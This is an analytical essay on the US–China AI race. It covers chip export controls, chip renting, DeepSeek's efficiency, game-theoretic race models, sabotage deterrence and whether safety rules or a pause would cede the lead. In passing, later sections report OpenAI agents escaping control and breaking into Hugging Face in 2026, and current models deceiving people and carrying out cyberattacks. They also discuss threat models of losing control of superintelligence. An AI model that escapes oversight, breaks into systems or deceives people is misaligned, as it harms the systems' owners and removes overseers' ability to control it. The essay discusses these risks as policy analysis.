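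Estimates of how much compute China rents vary a lot. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, suggested that renting might add more than 60 per cent to the compute China owns. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that rented chips made up over a third of China's total, but lowered this to about a fifth in November after improving its model. It thinks this share understates their importance, because foreign data centres are large enough to train leading models. It estimates that a third of China's compute suitable for such training was rented.

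The new rule may turn some of this trade into smuggling. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that small companies with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new tenants.

### Do efficient models make the controls pointless?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that the controls had failed. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model R1 was based on, for less than $6 million. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers had learned to do more with fewer chips.

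The best-known reply is Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), in which he argued that AI developers find cheaper methods all the time and usually spend the savings on training better models. DeepSeek's results were roughly in line with this trend. In a passage quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he said DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, "for a good deal less cost". He also put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, far less than the billions that some people had compared with DeepSeek's $6 million.

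Amodei had a separate explanation for how close R1, a reasoning model, came to its American rivals. He argued that training models to reason was new and companies had not yet spent much on it, so several could do it well. He expected this to change quickly as the leaders spent more. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, and that export controls could determine whether China got them.

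His first argument is convincing. A company with more compute can use the same efficient methods, especially when DeepSeek publishes them, and do more with them. But his forecast about reasoning models has been less accurate. Nearly two years later, Chinese laboratories still make good reasoning models and are still about six to eight months behind, though smuggled and rented chips and distillation probably helped.

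Commenters on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objected that if an American company built such a powerful model, China might steal it. One possible answer is that China would still need many chips to run it.

### Self-sufficiency and retaliation

Like Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, fears that the controls will leave China with a chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers. He has argued for years that American restrictions pushed Huawei, chipmakers and Chinese equipment companies to work together much more closely than before. Chinese manufacturers used to prefer foreign machines because they were better. Once they could no longer count on getting those machines, they had to help Chinese suppliers improve.

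Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip industry programmes years before 2022. That is true, so the controls did not create the policy, but they could still have made it more effective, because state money achieves more when companies want the product. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that some of the state's support was wasteful, including the way it allocated AI chips, and that the limits on equipment would be hard to overcome even with huge spending.

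DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If this works, it will show that Chinese chips can train a frontier model, and other companies may follow. Chinese companies would still be short of chips, because Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its newest ones in 2026, far fewer than they wanted.

China has also retaliated. A day after the American rule of December 2024, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. The next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that are refined mostly in China and needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. After trade talks, both governments suspended these measures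 for a year. According to Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, the American suspension ends on 10 November 2026.

The two governments were also fighting over tariffs, so the chip rules were only part of the reason for the rare-earth controls. But the episode shows that China can make the United States withdraw a restriction by threatening supplies that American industry needs. Advocates of export controls who consider only the harm to Chinese laboratories overlook this risk.

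Export controls also cost other countries money. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, much of it to serve Chinese customers. American companies may now rent the space instead, possibly at lower prices.

### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang argues that the United States should keep China reliant on American technology instead of pushing it to develop chips that Washington cannot control. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA software, and switching to another company's chips takes a lot of work. By his argument, if Chinese developers move to Huawei, they will improve its software and fund its research, and Huawei may then compete with Nvidia abroad. David Sacks similarly wants most of the world to use American technology.

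Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. This financial stake is a reason to check the argument carefully, but the argument could still be right.

One reply is that China's leaders have already decided against depending on American technology. Mike Kuiken, vice-chair of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says they intend to steal the technology, build it or both. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports his view. It has told Chinese companies to avoid these American chips at home, even though they badly want them, so it is unlikely to give up its own chip industry because Washington offers more chips.

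Another reply is that imports would add to Chinese production without replacing much of it. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so it would probably sell everything it made even if China imported chips. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* concludes that sales would increase China's supply of advanced compute and do little to slow its efforts to make its own chips.

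China's dependence on American chips also gives the United States limited leverage. The United States can use it only by threatening to stop sales, and by then China would already have bought chips that stay useful for training frontier models for about four years.

Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could make Chinese companies take domestic chips more seriously, but that progress will "take a while". This fits Ding's argument that chip controls make less sense the longer AI takes to affect national power.

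### Denying access to models

The United States can also try to keep its models, as well as its chips, out of Chinese hands. So far companies have done most of this themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models to customers in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Without that rule, a Chinese company could get access by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

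Anthropic wants the government to help restrict Chinese developers' access to American models, partly to prevent distillation and partly because these developers use the models to speed up their own research. The thousands of fraudulent accounts it has reported suggest that company bans are easy to evade. Anthropic also loses paying customers when it enforces its own bans, so its support for government restrictions is not simply self-interested.

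The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the models themselves by requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. BIS never enforced it, and the rule of November 2026 abolished this control along with the rest.

The Diffusion Rule did not apply to open-weight models. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a broader ban on exporting AI technology to China or importing it from there. Critics said this could make it a crime to publish an open-weight model or to download DeepSeek's. A ban on American open-weight releases would deny China little, because Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models. It would also leave developers in other countries with fewer alternatives to Chinese models.

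### How large is the slowdown?

Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if the United States had never imposed the controls. Researchers have instead estimated how large a lead a given compute advantage gives, or how much a tighter policy would add.

| Source | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Lead expected from 16 times China's training compute, without distillation | About 13 months |
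| ChinaTalk | Extra lead from the rule on foreign data centres, if enforced | About 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware | China's lag after that rule and new defences against distillation | Up to 9 months |
| Anthropic | Possible lead if the government closes the loopholes and stops distillation | 12 to 24 months |

Converting a gap in compute into months of delay is difficult. McGuire says the compute used for a frontier training run doubles about every six months. At that rate, a company with a sixteenth of the compute would be two years behind, while the Institute for Progress puts the delay at 13 months. Its figure is probably lower because methods also improve, so a company short of chips can later train a similar model with much less compute.

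Chinese laboratories have stayed around seven months behind, even though American companies have built up an enormous advantage in chips. The controls have probably stopped Chinese laboratories from narrowing or closing the gap, while smuggling, renting chips and distillation have kept it from widening. It is also possible that the controls do little, but the rationing at DeepSeek and Moonshot fits that explanation less well.

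If ChinaTalk is right, strict enforcement of the new rule could nearly double the lag. Even then, the lead would be at the lower end of what Anthropic hopes for. It would also be temporary unless China's chip production stayed far behind.

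## Does racing make a catastrophe more likely?

Testing a model for longer delays its release. If two countries want to finish first, each has a reason to test less, and the winner may be the one that took the bigger risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this worry into a short mathematical model, and writers on the AI race still build on it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

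Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team.

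A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both know this, and their enmity is 0.5. If A chose total safety, B could win with any safety level below 0.7. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to B, while letting A succeed would be worth only 0.5, so B would take the risk. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.6, where B no longer gains by undercutting it. B could then win only by going below 0.3, which would be worth at most 0.3, no more than it gets from a 60 per cent chance that A succeeds (0.6 × 0.5). So A wins, with a 40 per cent risk of disaster.

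When all the competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk of catastrophe would be 70 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader could choose total safety.

The calculation changes if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. Cutting it by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, and a win at that safety level is worth 0.5 more than a loss. But the cut would also raise the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

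With capabilities still between 0 and 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column of the table, more hostility and more teams each make a disaster more likely. But extra teams can reduce the danger in a case the table does not show, where capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The winner will then probably be highly capable, and highly capable teams take few risks.

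Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

These percentages depend on the assumed range of capabilities and are not forecasts. The model leaves out spies, treaties and wars, and it assumes that precautions always slow a team down. It is useful because it shows that sensible teams that all prefer a safe outcome can still end up taking very large risks.

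### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. Someone who thinks a disaster could cause human extinction may consider it many times worse than losing, and that can change the kind of game the two countries are playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and by racing if it expects the other to race. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

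*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which either game can arise. Two states, A and B, each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1. The tables below apply the paper's formulas to evenly matched states that get nothing if the other wins. Each cell shows A's expected payoff, then B's.

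If a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good, the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

If a disaster is four times as bad as a safe win is good, it is a stag hunt:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **A races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

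The switch happens when a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When a disaster is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state does better by pausing even if the other races.

Most people would probably say that extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But whether a state would match a rival's pause also depends on how likely a disaster is. If racing gave the same extra speed with only a 1 per cent risk, a disaster would have to be about 38 times as bad as a win is good before a state would match the pause. A government that agrees losing control would be terrible can therefore still have reason to race if it thinks this is unlikely. Amodei and Tegmark's disagreement over whether developers can control AGI is largely about which of these two games the countries are playing.

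The size of the prize also matters. If the loser still got 30 per cent of the value of winning, the switch would come at 0.8 instead of 1.6. The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If only one takes it seriously, the other will race regardless, and the worried government may then feel it has to race too.

The model's assumptions favour restraint, because a state that pauses can still win and then runs no risk. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, who were not asked how much danger a race would add. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is rising, but they rely mostly on open letters, opinion polls and government summits from 2023 and 2024. American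 voters' worries are weak evidence of what their president believes. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by changing the payoffs. They start with 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone has the highest payoff. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own.

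Only the order of these numbers matters, and the order comes from the authors' judgement. But the exercise shows that fear of a race between two reckless countries doesn't make restraint rational unless a country also believes that racing would be a mistake when its rival holds back. The authors don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, which is the situation many American advocates of racing think their country is in. They argue that nobody can be certain of this, and that restraint makes a rival less likely to race.

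### Being overtaken

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race has three dangers for the country that starts it: a rival might overtake it, it might provoke a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI. Rendall wrote the paper with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and Dung also worked on the model by Roussel and colleagues, so these papers are not independent judgements.

The country that starts a race may lose it. It may also do much of its rival's research, because a spy who steals a model's parameters gets the result of years of work at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects a company against a determined attack by a leading state. In 2025, people generally rated AI companies at level two or three. Better AI might help companies defend themselves, but it would also help thieves.

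Scott Alexander and others doubt that a small lead would bring dominance. If dominance requires a huge lead and theft keeps leads small, winning the race may bring much less than advocates of racing expect.

### Provoking a war

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of the case for racing and argue that they count against it. Suppose the first country with superintelligence really could disarm a nuclear power. Its rivals would then have every reason to attack the project before it was finished, with hackers or missiles. The project could avoid this in only three ways:

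- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and there is no need to beat them.
- Its rivals do not know how far the project has got. This is unlikely, because it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- Its rivals think they can still win. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Spying does not solve the problem, because the leader loses its lead if a rival can steal the research, and the rival has more reason to attack if it can't.

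This is a good argument against someone who is sure that superintelligence would bring military dominance, but it is less persuasive about what governments would do. Rendall and colleagues point out that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over computer research. However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

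A war could also start without a deliberate decision to stop the rival's project, and the security dilemma is most dangerous in this case. Governments cannot count AI the way they count missiles, and nobody can measure its abilities precisely. If the United States builds a system to protect its networks, Chinese officials may not be able to tell whether it could also attack theirs. Each side may then assume the worst, or both may enter a crisis, each believing it would win.

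Nuclear weapons make such mistakes more dangerous. A government that feared that AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers might prepare to fire at the first warning, even if the fear were unfounded. It might also let a machine decide whether to fire. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent.

James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If he is right and governments know it, they have less reason to strike first. They also have less reason to race, because winning would not let them disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

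### Losing control

Speed makes it harder to keep control of an AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities. These tests are useful only if somebody can stop development when a model fails, and a country that is racing will find it hard to stop. Some precautions also take time no matter how clever the AI is, because legislatures have to debate laws and governments have to negotiate treaties.

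Advocates of racing reply that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and such models may soon do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models help, but they answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. That is right as long as the amount of safety work done each month stays the same. A race would more likely reduce it, because companies would want their best researchers and most of their chips for the next model.

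Katzke and Futerman add that the case for racing assumes the most dangerous kind of progress. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump, which is also when methods of control that worked on earlier models are most likely to fail.

There is little direct evidence that competition between countries has made AI less safe so far. The escapes and break-ins of summer 2026 showed that leading American companies do not fully control their agents, but not that rivalry with China was the cause. Competition among American companies might have led to the same mistakes.

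A government that believed all this might still go ahead. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America holds back. The government considers the two outcomes equally bad, so building is the safer choice. Holding back would make sense only if it lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

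### Sabotage as an alternative

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, warns that officials in a close race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who had told Trump two months earlier that America must win the "AI war".

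Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument, sabotage costs a government less than trying to win the race and is more likely to protect it. A government would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Because every state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

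This idea has several problems, most of which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise:

- **Sabotage may not work.** Even countries at war have carried out few cyberattacks that did severe damage. Advanced AI projects would have strong defences, and might use their own AI to find and repair weaknesses.
- **It could lead to war.** If hacking failed, bombing would be the only threat left. A government might also bomb the wrong data centre, or one that was doing nothing dangerous.
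- **Everyone has to believe in it.** A government that does not think superintelligence is possible, or does not expect anyone to attack over it, will not be deterred.
- **It would not last.** Chips and methods keep improving, so developers may eventually be able to build superintelligence without a huge data centre that others can find and attack.
- **It might produce worse AI.** States would want systems that could overpower an enemy, and training AI to seek power over some people might make it harder for anyone to control.

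Deterrence might still buy time for safety research and negotiation, but it is unclear whether it would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear war.

The threat of sabotage weakens the case for racing even if it deters no one. A country that expects its rival to attack any successful project cannot count on finishing first, however fast its laboratories work.

### Does a large lead make the race safer?

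Defenders of racing have a good reply to much of this in Anthropic's argument that a comfortable lead is safer than a close race. Aschenbrenner wrote that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by doing extra safety work at the critical moment.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports them. At an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.1 to 0.6 lowers the risk of disaster from 90 per cent to 40 per cent. If the American lead grew and nothing else changed, the race would be safer.

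A real leader might not use its whole lead for safety. The leader does so in the model because winning by a wide margin brings no extra benefit, but a real company with a wide margin can charge more and win more customers, and it may think its models are already safe. American companies also compete with one another, so being a year ahead of China gives none of them time to spare unless they all slow down.

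The few precedents give little reason to expect that a leader will use its lead for safety. In 2023, when OpenAI had the best language model, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when it turned out to have no serious competitor. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety. They say that its cuts in early 2025 removed most of the federal employees working on AI, including some who worked on safety. The government has not abandoned safety work, since it still tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but testing a model is much easier than giving up a lead.

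How a country gets its lead also affects the danger. Suppose the United States speeds up enough to bring AGI forward by a year, gains six months on China, and spends all six on safety. It still reaches AGI six months sooner than it would have without racing, so everyone has less time to prepare. An advocate of racing could answer that researchers would learn more from six months with nearly finished AGI than from a year with weaker models. That may be true, but the benefit depends on the leader actually pausing development for those six months.

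Restricting the rival, for example with export controls, lengthens the lead without bringing AGI closer, so it is a better way to gain time than racing. But it can increase enmity, which cancels some or all of the benefit. In the model, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a safety level of 0.5. If controls doubled both, the safety level would still be 0.5. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, but China's controls on rare earths show that it does not simply accept restrictions.

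Seeking a lead could also make the race closer by persuading China's government, which is probably not racing now, to start. So far there is no measurable sign of this. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones through several years of American talk about a race. A crash programme by the Chinese state could narrow that gap by putting far more money and chips into a single project.

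Even a leader that slows down cannot make its rival careful. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a rival that would have a 12 per cent chance of winning if both countries behaved alike has a 38 per cent chance if it races while the leader pauses. Pausing is still the better choice for the leader if it thinks a disaster would be at least 1.4 times as bad as a win is good. But because the leader could then lose to a country that has taken fewer precautions, it has a reason to want its rival to slow down too, even if its lead is large.

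## Would slowing down at home hand the lead to China?

American politicians and AI companies often cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. They say safety rules take time and money to follow, and that the United States would lose its lead because China would not slow down too.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from 2025. At a Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In March, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May, the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China. The measure did not become law.

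The argument returned in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down. Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said he wanted to keep the American lead over China and that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, as quoted in Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

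Having to publish its safety policy delays a company very little, whereas it loses a year if it stops training models for that long. People who argue that slowing down would hand China the lead often treat all restraints as if they caused the same delay.

### What modest rules would cost

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of modest rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He supports such rules, so he has a reason to find their cost low, but he shows how he reached his estimate.

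He starts from the claim that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. He then looks at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These would make the largest companies publish their safety policies and what their models may do, and would protect whistleblowers. Companies would also have to test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government about any that could.

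He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for a company to do the work itself. Training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for outside audits and a way of checking where chips are, the rules he expects campaigners to ask for next. A 2 per cent rise in costs would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times.

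That can be converted into time. Models improve roughly in step with each doubling of compute, so a doubling is worth about the same number of months wherever a country starts. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, a 2 per cent cost is worth three to six days. The same method gives these results for other assumptions:

| Assumption | American compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
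| Safety rules add 2% to costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten sets of rules add 10% each | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| No safety rules, but large chip sales to China | About 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

Alexander considers all these cases himself, and takes the last from the Institute for Progress. He complains that David Sacks opposes safety rules because of China but supports chip exports. Sacks could reply that selling American technology abroad is a way of winning, but that would be hard to reconcile with his claim that every month of the lead counts.

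Assuming a different lead barely changes the result. The Institute for Progress's figures equate 16 times the compute with a 13-month lead. At that rate, losing 2 per cent of compute would shorten the lead by about three days, which is little even if the real lead is only seven months.

Alexander's treatment of delay is weaker. If a law made developers wait 90 days for approval before they continued training, they would lose three months however cheap the tests were, and spending more would not recover the time. None of the requirements he lists includes such a wait, but later laws might. The same delay would set developers back further if AI were speeding up its own development.

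His estimate also leaves out rules for organisations that use AI. A 2024 Colorado law requires schools, hospitals and employers that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year and to let people appeal. Alexander gives no figure for rules like these, but he thinks they could hurt the United States more, because they discourage ordinary organisations from adopting AI, and he expects China to compete hardest on adoption.

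Some safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and devices that track chips' locations would make smuggling harder.

### Does dropping the rules make a country safer?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that deregulation would make the United States less secure even if the race is real. He rejects the three assumptions that he says the case for deregulation rests on: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that moving faster without rules improves national security.

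Abiri argues that leads don't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is weak evidence, since Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind. He also says that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD instead of destroying the car industry, but AI companies may not respond to rules as carmakers did. Alexander's arithmetic is a better reason to think that modest rules are cheap.

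His point about security is stronger. If an American company releases a model that can help people make biological weapons, terrorists could use it against Americans as easily as against anyone else. The same is true of a Chinese model, so if each country drops its safeguards to keep up with the other, both face dangerous models from two sources instead of one. A lead over China would not protect the United States from a weapon that an American model had helped someone build.

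However, the two countries are deregulating differently. China already controls chatbots more tightly than the United States does, although its rules do little about weapons. The argument is about safeguards, and is much less useful for deciding whether a country should slow its research.

### What a long pause would cost

A long pause has to be assessed separately, because delay is its purpose. Most supporters of a pause want China to pause too. The campaign group PauseAI asks for an international treaty with enforcement. Alexander notes that even a joint pause could favour China, which could keep improving its chips while neither country trained new models. He expects China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035.

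If the United States stopped alone and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, they would reach today's American level in about seven months and then move ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they would take longer because they depend on having someone to follow. Followers can distill the leader's models, see which methods work, and buy the same training data months later for much less. The article estimates that without this help, Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones.

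On that estimate, the United States would still be a month or two ahead after a one-year pause, but China would lead by about ten months after a two-year pause. The one-year result probably overstates the American lead, because Chinese companies could keep learning from today's American models until they caught up.

Milder limits would reduce the American lead by less. If American companies gave up half their compute, the Institute for Progress's figures imply that they would lose a little over three months of their lead. ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets companies keep developing but makes them test new models for an extra six months before release. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the real gap might not shrink. But the rule would not slow AI progress inside the companies, where a loss of control might begin.

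Some of China's other supposed advantages would matter little during a pause. Qian says China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but still lacks the chips to use more of it for computing. She does not expect China's data to help much either. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries begin by training on largely the same text.

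### The plan to slow down and stay ahead

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI that automates AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

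The letter's signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Not all of them wanted a slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

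Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

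He does not want companies to stop training models. He wants to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous, and to spend it on learning to control them. In 2023, he argues, a slowdown would have achieved little, because studying the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something useful to study. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

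1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements could be illegal.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

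Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so he also asks Washington to widen that lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei wants action against smuggling, rented chips and distillation too.

By his own rule, a lead of about seven months is too short to allow a slowdown of a year or two. Either the lead would have to grow to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, or China would have to slow down too. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States could slow down by somewhat more than its measured lead, but probably not by two years.

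Qian could not find out in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and she thinks the implicit answer is the largest possible. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. A government could meet this objection by naming a figure for the lead in advance and slowing down once it reached that figure.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress suggest a narrower policy in their reply to the letter. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues propose that the government define when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. They aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm.

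In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for a law that would include limits on AI improving itself. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Objections to the plan

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times wrote that the essay's true purpose was to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei openly wants to keep China behind, but he had argued for chip controls long before the essay, so he did not need a safety plan as a pretext. Also, the plan's first two steps restrict companies in democracies.

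The newspaper also said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. A larger lead could make such an attack more likely. Amodei's best answer is that a Chinese lead would be worse. Bauschard replies that Amodei mostly asserts this without demonstrating it, and never explains how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

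Bauschard is less fair when he says Amodei assumes Chinese AI would stay obedient. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk losing control of their AI. But Amodei adds that American companies are "carefully preventing" this risk, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI incident that led him to write the essay.

Other critics point to Amodei's financial interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help it stay ahead. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

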